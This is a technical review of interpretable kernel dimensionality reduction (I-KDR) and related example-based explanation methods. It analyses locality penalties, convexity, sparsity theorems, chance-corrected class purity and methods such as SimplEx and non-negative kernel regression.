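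The paper motivates the penalty with the double sum but states the algorithm in matrix form, so it is unclear which one produced the reported results. High class purity is compatible with both. Anyone who reimplements I-KDR should choose the formula deliberately and report the number of non-zero weights per dimension, which is where the two should differ most.

### Why the weight update may not be convex

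The between-class term can make the weight update non-convex. For one dimension, the term equals aᵀKMKa, where M is a matrix with a 1 for each pair of examples from different classes and a 0 for every other pair.

An example belongs to the same class as itself, so the diagonal of M contains only zeros. M is symmetric, so its eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is zero. Since M is not zero everywhere, it must have both positive and negative eigenvalues, which makes it indefinite. The expression therefore curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. KMK is also indefinite if K is invertible, as it is for a Gaussian kernel and distinct examples.

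The three examples above confirm this. If we count each pair once, the between-class term is 0.38 with all the weight on example 1 and 0.40 with all the weight on example 3. A convex function could be at most 0.39 halfway between them, but the term is 0.69 there. This helps interpretability because it penalizes mixing the two classes. Splitting the weight between examples 1 and 2, which share a class, leaves the term at 0.38.

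M also determines how large ζ must be to restore convexity. M is the all-ones matrix minus a matrix B that has ones for pairs from the same class and zeros elsewhere. The non-zero eigenvalues of B are the class sizes, so no eigenvalue of M is below minus the size of the largest class. The penalty with the constant ζ adds ζKK to λKMK, which gives K(λM + ζI)K, where I is the identity matrix. The resulting quadratic term is convex if ζ is at least λ times the size of the largest class.

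The matrix form of the locality penalty is convex, so it doesn't make the optimisation any harder. The variance favours short lists, but it is concave and therefore harder to optimise. Using it would subtract μK from the expression and could make the update non-convex again.

### Penalties anchored at a point

I-KDR's penalty measures how far the examples in a dimension lie from each other. Methods that explain a single input usually measure how far the examples lie from that input. The two are closely related. For weights that sum to one, any point y and the weighted mean m,

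Σ_s a_s ‖x_s − y‖² = ‖y − m‖² + Σ_s a_s ‖x_s − m‖²

This follows from writing x_s − y as (x_s − m) + (m − y) and expanding the square. The cross term contains Σ_s a_s (x_s − m), which is zero by the definition of m. The same holds in feature space with φ(x_s) in place of x_s.

The left-hand side is a locality penalty anchored at y, and the right-hand side splits it into the error of approximating y by m and the variance of the examples. In the example with three points, if y is example 1 and examples 1 and 2 each get half the weight, the anchored penalty is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, of which 0.05 is error and 0.05 is variance. If y can vary freely, the penalty is smallest at y = m, where only the variance remains. I-KDR's penalty is thus an anchored penalty in which the anchor is optimized separately for each dimension.

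Local coordinate coding, which Yu and Zhang (2009) introduced in *High Dimensional Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*, gives a reason to want a small variance. It represents an input x by a weighted sum of reference points, with weights that sum to one but may be negative. Yu and Zhang then ask how well one can estimate a smooth function g at x from its values at the reference points. One version of their bound is

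|g(x) − Σ_s a_s g(x_s)| ≤ α‖x − m‖ + β Σ_s |a_s| ‖x_s − m‖²

The constant α limits how steep g is, and β limits how quickly its slope changes. If the weights are non-negative, the last sum is exactly the variance.

If g(x) = x², the reference points −1 and 1, weighted equally, reconstruct x = 0 exactly but give an estimate of 1 for g(0), which is 0. The points −0.1 and 0.1, also weighted equally, reconstruct x exactly too, and give an estimate of 0.01. In both cases the error equals the weighted variance of the reference points. An explanation based on distant examples can therefore reproduce an embedding exactly and still mislead a reader who assumes that the input shares the examples' properties.

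In practice, Yu and Zhang replace the distances to m with distances to x and minimise

‖x − m‖² + c Σ_s |a_s| ‖x_s − x‖²

where the constant c sets the strength of the penalty. For non-negative weights, the identity shows what this replacement does. The objective equals (1 + c)‖x − m‖² plus c times the variance, so the only change is that accurate reconstruction counts for more.

Yu and Zhang compared local coordinate coding with ordinary sparse coding, which uses an ℓ1 penalty that ignores distance. They used both methods to predict a function on a Swiss roll, a sheet rolled up in three dimensions. Both methods used the same 128 randomly chosen reference points and learned from 500 labelled points. The typical prediction error was 4.39 for sparse coding and 0.50 for local coordinate coding. Sparse coding had given non-zero weights to distant reference points. Yu and Zhang conclude that locality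 implies sparsity, but not the reverse. Local coordinate coding also produced mostly non-negative weights without requiring them, which suggests that I-KDR's constraint may do little harm when the examples are close.

Local coordinate concept factorization applies the idea to components built from training examples, which makes it look very similar to I-KDR. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, each component, or concept, is a non-negative combination u_r = Σ_j w_jr x_j of training inputs. The method reconstructs every input x_i as a weighted sum of concepts, with weights v_ri, and adds the penalty

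Σ_i Σ_r |v_ri| ‖u_r − x_i‖²

Inputs therefore use nearby concepts. But the penalty depends on a concept only through its position u_r, so the concept's examples can be far apart. On a line, a concept at 0 gets the same penalty whether it consists of one example at 0 or two examples at −1 and 1. I-KDR's variance is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If a concept's weights sum to one, the penalty would increase by exactly this variance if it measured the distance from x_i to each of the concept's examples instead of to u_r. Without that change, a list of a concept's examples could be a poor explanation of it.

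### When anchored penalties guarantee short lists

Anchored penalties have one advantage over the variance, a theorem about how many examples they select. The theorem uses the Delaunay triangulation, which divides the region spanned by a set of points into simplices so that the sphere through the corners of each simplex has no other point of the set inside it. In two dimensions the simplices are triangles, and in d dimensions each has d + 1 corners.

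Suppose that the reference points don't all lie in one flat subspace of lower dimension, that no d + 2 of them lie on a common sphere, and that y is a weighted average of them. Many lists of simplex weights may reconstruct y exactly. The list with the lowest anchored penalty Σ_s a_s ‖x_s − y‖² puts weight only on corners of the Delaunay simplex that contains y, so it has at most d + 1 non-zero weights. Tasissa and colleagues proved this for points inside a simplex, and *Locality Regularized Reconstruction* (Mueller, Murphy and Tasissa, 2024) extended the result to points on the boundary.

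The proof follows from the identity above. Let c be the centre and R the radius of the sphere through the corners of the simplex that contains y. For every list that reconstructs y exactly, m = y, and applying the identity at c gives

Σ_s a_s ‖x_s − y‖² = Σ_s a_s ‖x_s − c‖² − ‖y − c‖²

The last term is the same for all such lists. The first term on the right equals R² when all the weight is on the corners of the simplex. Every other reference point is further than R from c, so giving it any weight makes the sum larger.

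For points on a line, the simplices are the intervals between neighbouring points. With reference points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and y = 1.5, the locality penalty is 0.25 for equal weights on 1 and 2, 1.25 for equal weights on all four, and 2.25 for equal weights on 0 and 3.

The penalty is linear in the weights and therefore convex. This doesn't contradict the result of Li and colleagues. An ordinary sparsity penalty favors short lists regardless of which examples they contain, whereas the anchored penalty gives each example its own coefficient, based on its distance from y.

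Exact reconstruction is often impossible or undesirable with noisy data, so Mueller and colleagues studied weights that minimise ½‖m − y‖² plus ρ times the anchored penalty. They proved that at most d + 1 weights are non-zero for every positive ρ, but the points with non-zero weights may belong to the wrong simplex. If y lies inside a simplex, ρ < δ/C guarantees the right one. Here δ is the squared distance from y to the boundary of its simplex, and C is the difference between the largest and smallest squared distances from y to the reference points.

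This condition can be much stricter than necessary. For y = 1.4 on the same line, it requires ρ < 0.067, yet the solution uses the points 1 and 2 for every ρ below 2. However, a larger ρ makes the reconstruction less accurate. At ρ = 0.5, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, which reconstruct 1.3 instead of 1.4. For ρ ≥ 2, the solution uses only the point 1.

If y lies outside the convex hull of the reference points, no combination reproduces it exactly, and a small ρ typically selects the simplex next to the hull's closest point to y. If more than d + 1 points lie on a sphere with none inside it, as on a regular grid, several sets of weights can have the same lowest penalty. At the centre of a square, the penalty is the same with half the weight on each of two opposite corners as with a quarter on each of the four. Even without ties, a small change in y can change the weights a lot if the simplex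 is long and thin, and a change that moves y into another simplex replaces at least one example.

The theorem is also somewhat relevant to I-KDR. A dimension's activations depend on its weights only through the mean m, so two lists with the same mean define the same dimension. When the feature space has few dimensions, many lists can share a mean, and the one that uses the corners of a Delaunay simplex has the lowest variance. The within-class term might still favour a different list, because it also depends on the class totals.

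With the Gaussian kernel that Hosseini and Hammer use, however, the theorem does not shorten the list. A Gaussian kernel places N distinct examples at linearly independent points of the feature space. These points are the corners of a simplex, so the theorem allows the list to include all N examples. Each mean also corresponds to exactly one list, so the penalty cannot affect which list represents a given mean. Working with the original features would rarely help, since most of their data sets have more features than examples. The sonar recordings are the clearest exception, with 208 examples and 60 features, and even there the limit is 61 examples.

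Approximate reconstruction can still give short lists in such a space if ρ is large enough. Suppose two examples have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and y has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second. Minimising the objective of Mueller and colleagues in the feature space gives the second example a weight of 0.3 − 0.4ρ, so that example drops out at ρ = 0.75. The length of the list then depends on the user's choice of ρ, and a shorter list has a larger reconstruction error.

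Lists can also be far shorter in practice than the theorem's limit. Tasissa and colleagues represented about 35,000 images of handwritten digits as weighted averages of 500 reference images. Each image has 784 pixels, so the theorem's limit is 785 reference images per digit, more than the 500 available, but most digits used at most five. The method learns the reference images along with the weights, so they are synthetic, and a reader who looks at the five behind a digit cannot trace them to particular training examples.

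## Benchmark experiments: class purity and accuracy on labelled data

Hosseini and Hammer tested I-KDR on eight labelled data sets. They measured how much each dimension draws on a single class and how well the embedding separates the classes.

Their measure of the first property is weight purity. If c_q is the sum of a dimension's weights on the examples of class q, the purity of the dimension is

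max_q c_q / Σ_q |c_q|

An embedding's purity is the average purity of its dimensions. The invented face dimension, with 0.90 of its weight on Anna's photographs, has a purity of 0.90. The simplex constraint makes the denominator 1 for I-KDR, so a dimension's purity is the largest share of its weight on any one class. The absolute values matter only for methods that allow negative weights.

### Results on eight data sets

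The data sets range from 60 to 4,852 examples. Yale and XM2VTS50 contain face photographs, and Colon, Gli85 and CNS contain gene-expression measurements from tissue samples. The others are sonar recordings, emails from the DBWorld mailing list, and newsgroup posts about computers (20NG).

Hosseini and Hammer used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. They labelled test examples with a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns the label of the training example with the closest embedding. They compared I-KDR with seven other kernel methods, tuning all of them on the training parts. Of those seven, LDR was the most accurate on every data set. It is a supervised method designed to find the dimensions that carry the most information about the labels.

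| Data set | Examples | Classes | Accuracy, I-KDR (%) | Accuracy, LDR (%) | Lead in examples | Purity, I-KDR | Purity, sparse kernel PCA | Purity, kernel Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 165 | 15 | 79.4 | 72.8 | 11 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Sonar | 208 | 2 | 87.0 | 86.8 | <1 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Colon | 62 | 2 | 83.4 | 75.1 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 20NG | 4,852 | 4 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 242 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
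| Gli85 | 85 | 2 | 76.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| CNS | 60 | 2 | 73.0 | 68.8 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DBWorld | 64 | 2 | 88.2 | 87.7 | <1 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| XM2VTS50 | 1,180 | 20 | 95.5 | 92.7 | 34 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

I-KDR had the highest accuracy and purity on all eight datasets. Two other supervised methods, KDR and SDR, had purities between 0.58 and 0.86.

The accuracy results are less decisive than the percentages suggest. The largest lead, 8 points on Colon, corresponds to about five tissue samples. If I-KDR classified those five correctly, LDR got them wrong, and the two methods agreed on the other 57, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. Any further disagreements that cancelled out would raise it. Hosseini and Hammer used a t-test at the 5% level, but any two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share eight-ninths of their examples. The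 results from the ten parts are not independent, so an ordinary t-test is likely to overstate the significance of the differences. The leads on 20NG and XM2VTS50 are much better evidence because they are based on many more examples.

Some of the competing methods were also easy to beat. CNS has 39 patients in one class and 21 in the other, so always guessing the larger class would be right 65% of the time, and four of the seven competing methods scored lower than that. On Gli85, which has 59 tumours in one class and 26 in the other, the same guess would be right 69% of the time, and five methods scored lower. I-KDR beat this baseline by 8 percentage points on CNS and 7 on Gli85, so its embedding contains some information about the labels on these datasets, though not much.

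Weighting the features with several kernels raised I-KDR's accuracy on every data set, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. It reached 97.7% on XM2VTS50 with 17 of 1,024 features, and 89.3% on Colon with 25 of 2,000. Some competing methods used fewer features on particular data sets, and one of them, MKL-TR, was 0.03 points more accurate on Sonar.

The results table contains at least one error. It lists 93 and 543 selected features for two of the rival methods on Sonar, which has only 60. Both entries, including their accuracies, are identical to those for Yale in the row above, so someone probably copied them by mistake. This doesn't affect I-KDR's own figures, but the table can't be used to compare it with those two methods on Sonar.

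### How much purity to expect by chance

Raw purities from different data sets are not comparable, because the score of a dimension with equal weight on every example depends on the class sizes. On Gli85, such a dimension would score 0.69, because 69% of the tumours belong to one class, so a purity of 0.84 is only 0.15 higher. On Yale, which has 11 photographs of each of 15 people, it would score only 0.07.

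The usual correction subtracts the purity expected by chance, P₀, and rescales the result:

(P − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

A value of 0 then means no better than chance, and 1 means that each dimension draws on a single class. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, also use a chance-corrected purity to measure how strongly a crystal's nearest neighbours in a neural network's embedding match it in label.

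For I-KDR, a simple choice of P₀ is the share of the largest class. This gives the following for five data sets with known class sizes:

| Data set | Largest class's share | I-KDR, corrected | Sparse kernel PCA, corrected | Kernel Fisher, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Sonar | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Colon | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| CNS | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
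| Gli85 | 0.69 | 0.48 | −0.01 | −0.41 |

I-KDR still leads by a wide margin, but the correction changes the order of the data sets. Yale has the lowest raw purity of the eight, and Hosseini and Hammer attribute the lower values on Yale and CNS to substantial overlap between the classes. After the correction, Yale has the highest value of these five. Overlap may explain the lower value on CNS, but most of Yale's apparent disadvantage comes from comparing a 15-class problem with two-class problems.

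The largest class's share is the right baseline only for dimensions that spread their weight over many examples, because shorter lists are purer by chance. If a dimension gives equal weight to n examples drawn at random from two large classes of the same size, its expected purity is 1 for n = 1, 0.75 for n = 2, 0.62 for n = 10 and 0.54 for n = 100. So sparse kernel PCA's purity of 0.64 on Sonar is about what ten random recordings would give.

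A better baseline keeps each dimension's weights, shuffles the class labels among the training examples many times, and takes the average purity as P₀. This accounts for the class sizes and the number of examples in each dimension. The published results aren't enough to calculate it, because Hosseini and Hammer don't report how many examples I-KDR's dimensions use. That number could change the corrected purity a lot. If I-KDR's dimensions on Sonar typically consisted of two equally weighted recordings, P₀ would be about 0.75 and the corrected purity would fall from 0.74 to 0.52.

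In the extreme case, a dimension consists of a single training example. Its purity is 1 whichever example it is, and its locality penalty is the lowest possible if the penalty is the variance. Using the similarity to each of 50 randomly chosen training examples as a dimension would give a higher purity than I-KDR achieved on any data set, without any learning. With shuffled labels, P₀ would also be 1, so the corrected purity would be undefined. This is reasonable because purity gives no information about such dimensions.

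### Signed weights distort the comparison

Purity is easy to interpret for I-KDR, but several of the competing methods have negative weights, which can cancel positive ones within a class. Suppose a dimension has weights of +1 and −1 on two examples of class A and +0.1 on an example of class B. The total for A is zero, so the formula gives a purity of 1 and assigns the dimension to B. If we add up absolute values instead, A has 95% of the weight.

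The formula can also understate purity. If the weights of a dimension sum to zero, as they do in centred kernel PCA, the positive and negative class totals cancel out. The largest total is then at most half of the denominator, so the purity cannot exceed 0.5, even if the dimension draws on only two examples. All the rival methods in the purity comparison scored above 0.5, so either their weights didn't sum to zero or Hosseini and Hammer didn't compute their purities with the printed formula.

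Kernel Fisher analysis probably suffers most from this. With two classes, it looks for a direction that separates their averages, which in the simplest case is the average of class A minus the average of class B. The class totals are then +1 and −1, and the purity is 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes. Yet the dimension might separate the classes perfectly, and a reader could describe it as "A rather than B". Taking absolute values would not change the score. Purity therefore tests whether a dimension can be named after one class, which is narrower than whether it is readable.

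With two classes, the between-class differences that kernel Fisher analysis tries to maximise all lie along one direction, so the objective determines one dimension and leaves the rest arbitrary. Yet Hosseini and Hammer plotted ten dimensions of each method for the two-class Sonar data. I-KDR's dimensions form two groups, each tied mostly to one class. The kernel Fisher dimensions show hardly any pattern, but nine of the ten could not have been expected to show one. If the purities for the two-class data sets also average over surplus dimensions, the low figures for kernel Fisher analysis give little information about the one dimension its objective determines.

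Sparse kernel PCA seems a fairer comparison, although its weights can also be negative. But it ignores labels by design, so the gap in purity between it and I-KDR doesn't isolate the effect of choosing neighbouring examples.

### Labels, non-negativity or locality?

Hosseini and Hammer present purity as a way to evaluate the effect of the locality penalty, but they report no run of I-KDR without the penalty (μ = 0), which this would require. They compare the two cases only in a schematic drawing, where a dimension mixes circles and squares without the penalty and is confined to a neighbourhood of circles with it. In the experiments, I-KDR differs from each competing method in several ways, including its constraints, its locality penalty and how it uses labels.

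Labels alone could produce the reported purities. A dimension that weights all members of one class equally has a purity of 1, even if those members are scattered across the feature space. I-KDR's within-class term can similarly move weight towards a single class.

The CNS results give some indirect evidence that the labels helped raise I-KDR's purity. In the best of the three unsupervised rivals' embeddings, an example and its nearest neighbour had the same label 64% of the time, compared with about 55% by chance. If a dimension gave equal weight to an example and nine neighbours that each matched its label 64% of the time, the example's class would hold about 68% of the weight. I-KDR's purity was 0.83. Unusually pure regions or very short lists of examples could explain the difference, but help from the labels is at least as plausible.

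An experiment with one of the group's earlier methods included a baseline that more closely approximates locality without labels. Hosseini and colleagues tested non-negative kernel sparse coding on four sets of motion recordings, covering everyday movements, cricket umpires' signals, the facial movements of people speaking single words, and squats. The sets had between 87 and 575 recordings and 9 to 25 classes. That baseline was kernel k-means, which uses no labels and divides the recordings into clusters with small variance. If a cluster is treated as a dimension, its members have equal, non-negative weights, and its variance is the quantity in I-KDR's original locality penalty.

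They calculated the same purity as for I-KDR but reported it only for the best and the worst dimension:

| Data set | Non-negative sparse coding, worst (%) | Kernel K-SVD, worst (%) | Kernel k-means, worst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday movements | 100 | 76 | 50 |
| Umpires' signals | 100 | 44 | 16 |
| Spoken words | 98.1 | 56 | 50 |
| Squats | 100 | 87 | 60 |

The best k-means dimension had a purity of 100% on all four sets, so grouping nearby examples without labels can produce both completely pure and badly mixed dimensions on the same data. This is a reason not to assume that a compact neighbourhood will match a class. It doesn't quite test I-KDR's penalty, though, because k-means must put every recording in some cluster, whereas I-KDR can leave ambiguous examples out.

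Non-negative sparse coding reaches near-perfect purity because its supervised version directly pushes minority classes out of each dimension. During training, it measures how much each class contributes to a dimension, then shrinks only the weights of the classes that contribute less. The method has no locality penalty, so its results show that locality isn't necessary for high purity. They don't isolate the effect of non-negativity, because the kernel K-SVD baseline, which also used labels, lacked both the non-negativity constraint and this selective shrinking.

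Hosseini and Hammer's confident kernel sparse coding reconstructs each example from a few dictionary elements, which correspond to I-KDR's dimensions. Each element is a non-negative combination of a limited number of training examples. During training, a penalty discourages contributions from other classes. For a new input, whose class is unknown, a similar penalty favours reconstructions that draw on only one class. On three data sets, this method and non-negative kernel sparse coding had the highest purities of five methods, which Hosseini and Hammer attribute to the non-negativity constraint that both use.

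That explanation has some support, because at least two of the other three methods also used labels, so access to labels alone cannot account for the difference. But methods can use the same labels very differently, and the two best-performing methods both push individual dictionary elements towards one class. Running confident kernel sparse coding with signed weights and everything else unchanged would have settled the question.

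The nearest thing to an ablation comes from the prototype method IMKPL. Hosseini and Hammer evaluated it on seven data sets with 111 to 6,000 examples and 3 to 101 classes. Their interpretability score for a prototype with weights u_s is

100 × purity × exp(−Σ_s,t u_s u_t ‖φ(x_s) − φ(x_t)‖²)

The second factor is lower when the examples are farther apart, so the score reflects locality as well as purity. Neither factor can exceed 1, so the purity, as a percentage, is at least as high as the score. IMKPL averaged between 91 and 97. On Isolet, a set of recordings of spoken letters, it scored 96, compared with 84 for the best competing method.

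These scores require extremely compact prototypes. Since IMKPL's prototypes have length one, the exponential factor becomes exp(−2(S² − 1)) if identical inputs have a similarity of 1, where S is the sum of the weights. The weighted average similarity among the prototype's examples, including each example's similarity to itself, is 1/S². A prototype with all its weight in one class reaches 96 only if this average is 0.98, so its examples must be near-duplicates or one of them must carry almost all the weight. A single random example gets a perfect score, as it does with plain purity.

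Hosseini and Hammer also varied IMKPL's settings one at a time on Isolet. Varying λ, which sets the strength of IMKPL's label-dependent distance penalty, from 0 to 0.6 had little effect on the interpretability score. Locality may contribute more than this result suggests, because λ = 0 removes the distance and label penalties together, while the penalty on each prototype's total weight, controlled by τ, still favours nearby examples. Increasing τ raised the score almost steadily and hardly changed accuracy.

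In the same study, allowing each prototype to use more examples lowered the score to about 87, where it levelled off. Hosseini and Hammer attribute this levelling off to non-negativity. But the terms controlled by λ and τ were still active, so they might have contributed just as much. Hosseini and Hammer would have had to remove the non-negativity constraint to measure its effect.

For I-KDR, a convincing test would compare the full method with three variants: one with μ = 0, one without the two label terms, and one trained and scored on the same shuffled labels. The last variant would show how much purity I-KDR can impose on classes unrelated to the data. The number of examples per dimension should also be reported for each run, because the locality penalty could raise purity merely by shortening the lists of examples.

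### Accuracy and readability

I-KDR was at least as accurate as seven other kernel methods on these eight data sets. Hosseini and Hammer conclude that their interpretability constraints do not sacrifice its ability to separate classes, but they report no run without the constraints for comparison. They also give no purity figure for LDR, the most accurate of the other methods, so its trade-off between purity and accuracy is unknown.

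Methods with higher purity do not always have higher accuracy. Sparse kernel PCA had higher purity but lower accuracy than kernel Fisher analysis on all eight data sets. This could partly reflect how the purity formula treats contrasts between classes.

The results for confident kernel sparse coding resemble those for I-KDR. It had the highest average accuracy over ten random splits on all five of its data sets, leading the next-best method by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Hosseini and Hammer deliberately compared it only with other kernel-based sparse-coding methods, not with neural networks. Making dimensions readable may therefore sacrifice little accuracy within this family of methods but still result in lower accuracy than the best available classifier.

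IMKPL's results are more mixed. Hosseini and Hammer also tested a version that used a fixed average of the kernels instead of learned kernel weights. It scored 88 to 95 for interpretability, against 71 to 82 for MKLDPL, the most accurate rival, but it was 1.4 to 6.7 points less accurate than MKLDPL on all seven data sets. With learned weights, which MKLDPL also uses, IMKPL was 2.3 to 4.5 points more accurate than MKLDPL. Learning the kernel weights thus appears to have affected accuracy more than the constraints on the prototypes did.

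Increasing purity reduces accuracy only slightly in these experiments, which is unsurprising because both measures use the same labels. A dimension built from one class helps a classifier recognise that class. The loss could be larger on a task that the labels don't cover, such as finding photographs with similar lighting.

Nearest-neighbour accuracy is also a weak test of readability. In the crystal embeddings that Stepurko and Laulainen studied, predicting a property from the nearest neighbours often worked almost as well as a trained model, although the crystals did not form distinct clusters by property. On the motion recordings, plain nearest-neighbour classification using the original distances between recordings matched non-negative sparse coding on squats (100%) and came within 0.7 points of it on spoken words. On everyday movements, the difference was 4.5 points, or one recording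 out of 22.

Even a pure dimension can respond to the wrong class, because weight purity measures only which training examples make up a dimension. IMKPL's evaluation also measures how test examples use the prototypes. On the gene-expression dataset CLL_SUB, the interpretability score of 91 implies that on average at least 91% of a prototype's weight came from a single class. When IMKPL reconstructed test examples, only 75% of a prototype's use came from examples of that class, so naming the prototypes after their training examples would give the wrong class for a quarter of their use.

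In the motion experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, non-negative sparse coding reconstructed recordings less accurately than kernel K-SVD on two datasets, although both methods classified them equally well. On spoken words, both classified 97.3% of the recordings correctly, but the reconstruction error was 14.5% for the non-negative method and 7.8% for kernel K-SVD. On umpires' signals, accuracy was again equal, and the errors were 11.1% and 10.1%. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the non-negativity constraint. On the other two datasets, the non-negative method had the smaller error.

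## Reconstruction experiments: explaining a single embedding by a few examples

Non-negative mixtures can also explain the embeddings of a trained neural network. Without changing the network, the user looks for which examples, mixed in which proportions, reproduce the embedding of one input. A doctor could learn, for example, that a risk model places a new patient between two earlier ones. The weights are specific to each input, whereas in I-KDR they are specific to each dimension.

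### SimplEx: a mixture of examples the user has chosen

Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, introduced a method of this kind called SimplEx. The user first picks a corpus, a set of C reference examples. They can come from the training data but don't have to, so a doctor can choose patients they know. SimplEx records the embedding h_c of each corpus example in the network's last hidden layer, and the embedding h of the input. It then looks for the weights w_c that minimise

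‖h − Σ_c w_c h_c‖²

under the simplex constraint. To enforce the constraint, SimplEx gives each example an unrestricted score and turns the scores into weights with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. It adjusts the scores by gradient descent.

A softmax never returns a weight of exactly zero, so short lists need an extra penalty. If the user wants K examples, SimplEx penalises the sum of all but the K largest weights. For weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and K = 2, the penalty is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. Unlike an ℓ1 penalty, which is constant under the simplex constraint, this penalty varies with the weights. It is also concave, so it can favour short lists. The published formula applies the penalty to the scores instead of the weights, which would not remove any examples, because a score of zero still gives a positive weight. A reimplementation should penalise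 the weights.

SimplEx uses the last hidden layer because the output scores are a linear function of it. The input's score for each class is therefore approximately the weighted average of the corpus examples' scores, with the same weights as for the embedding. This does not hold for probabilities. Suppose two examples have equal weight, and the score for survival is 4 higher than the score for death in one and 1 lower in the other. In the mixture, the survival score is 1.5 higher, which corresponds to a survival probability of 0.82, but the average of the two examples' own probabilities is 0.63.

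The weighted averages of the corpus embeddings make up their convex hull. If h lies outside it, no mixture reproduces h exactly, and the remaining distance, called the residual, shows that the corpus cannot fully explain the input. Crabbé and colleagues tested the residual on a model that predicts deaths from prostate cancer. They used American patients for both the training data and the corpus, then mixed 100 American with 100 British test patients, who tend to be older and at earlier stages of the disease. Ranking the patients by residual identified the British ones more reliably than ranking them by their distance from an average of their seven nearest corpus neighbours. When they mixed handwritten letters into a test set of digits, the two methods identified the letters about equally well.

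A small residual is less informative than a large one because SimplEx has no locality penalty, so the mixture may consist of distant examples that don't resemble the input. Users should therefore also check the distances to the listed examples.

The explanation also depends on the corpus. Crabbé and colleagues explained the model's wrong prediction for one British patient twice, first with a corpus of 1,000 American patients and then with one of 1,000 British patients. The American list contained very similar patients whom the model had classified correctly, so the prediction looked trustworthy. The model had also misclassified the most relevant patient in the British list.

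### Tracing the mixture to features

SimplEx can also show which features of the corpus examples matter. It starts from a baseline input x_0, such as a black image or an average patient, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to corpus example c. Along the way it adds up how much the change in each feature moves the embedding. If g is the function that turns inputs into embeddings, the total for feature i is

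j_ci = (x_ci − x_0i) ∫ ∂g/∂x_i dt

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the example. The result is a vector, called the integrated Jacobian. To reduce it to one number, SimplEx measures how far it points from the baseline's embedding towards the input's, as a fraction of the distance between them. A positive number means that the feature moves the example's embedding in the direction of the input's. Multiplied by the example weights and added up over all features and examples, these numbers total one if the mixture reproduces the embedding exactly.

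The numbers describe features of the corpus examples. They might highlight the loop of a 9 in a corpus image, but they don't show which pixels of the new image produced its embedding.

Crabbé and colleagues tested SimplEx's pixel rankings by blackening the highest-ranked pixels in 500 corpus images and reconstructing 100 test digits again. When they blackened only a few pixels, the residuals grew considerably more with SimplEx's rankings than with those from Integrated Gradients, a standard method for attributing a network's output to input features. The two methods had the same effect when many pixels were blackened. The test somewhat favours SimplEx because the residuals measure damage to the embedding, while Integrated Gradients targets the output.

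### How many examples a reconstruction needs

Crabbé and colleagues measured reconstruction accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always equals the average. They tested the cancer model with a corpus of 100 patients and a digit classifier with a corpus of 1,000 images. Each network's last hidden layer has 50 dimensions, so an exact mixture may need as many as 51 examples. SimplEx reached an R² close to 1 for both the embeddings and the output scores, and its accuracy levelled off at about five examples.

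Averages of the K nearest corpus neighbours were less accurate than SimplEx, whether the neighbours had equal weights or weights that fell with distance. They were most accurate with a small K and got worse as a larger K added more distant examples, which SimplEx could give almost no weight.

SimplEx should have a lower error than the nearest-neighbour average by design, because it searches for the best list of K non-negative weights that sum to one, and the average is one such list. Its success confirms that the search works and that few examples are enough for these networks. It doesn't show whether a reader learns more from the five examples SimplEx selects than from the five nearest, which have the advantage of resembling the input.

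The representer formula of Yeh and colleagues did far worse at reproducing the output scores, with an R² of about −7 for the digits and −66 million for the patients. However, the formula requires the whole training set and fully converged training. Crabbé and colleagues gave it only the corpus, and they note that deep networks rarely converge fully. The formula also divides by the strength of the length penalty used in training, which was 0.1 for the digits and 0.00001 for the patients. This magnifies any error 10,000 times more for the patients, and R² squares the error, which is enough to account for the gap between the two figures. These results show that the formula can't be cut down to a small corpus, but they are not a fair test of its intended use.

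### Non-negative kernel regression: dropping redundant neighbours

A user who wants the listed examples to resemble the input can restrict the fit to its neighbours. Non-negative kernel regression (NNK) does this in two steps. Shekkizhar and Ortega (2019), in *Graph Construction from Data using Non Negative Kernel regression (NNK Graphs)*, developed it to decide which points in a data set to connect. NNK first finds the k nearest neighbours of the input x, then chooses weights θ_s ≥ 0 for them that minimise

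‖φ(x) − Σ_s θ_s φ(x_s)‖²

The weights don't have to sum to one. The fit requires only kernel values and takes time proportional to at most k³, so it stays fast for a few dozen candidates.

Neighbours compete for weight because NNK takes account of how similar they are to each other. Suppose there are two, with similarities s₁ and s₂ to the input and r to each other, and every point has a similarity of 1 to itself. Without the non-negativity constraint, the best weights are

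θ₁ = (s₁ − r s₂) / (1 − r²) and θ₂ = (s₂ − r s₁) / (1 − r²)

Both are positive exactly when

r < s₁/s₂ < 1/r

If s₁ = 0.9, s₂ = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the ratio s₁/s₂ is 1.5, which lies between 0.5 and 2, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If r rises to 0.7, the upper limit falls to 1.43, so the second neighbour's weight becomes zero and the first's becomes 0.9. The range of ratios that gives both neighbours a positive weight narrows as the neighbours become more alike.

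For a Gaussian kernel, the farther neighbour gets a positive weight only if it lies on the input's side of a plane through the closer neighbour. This plane is at right angles to the line from the input to the closer neighbour. With the input at (0, 0) and the closer neighbour at (1, 0), a farther neighbour at (2, 1) gets zero weight and one at (0.5, 2) gets a positive weight. The bandwidth σ affects the size of the weights but not which of the two neighbours have a positive weight.

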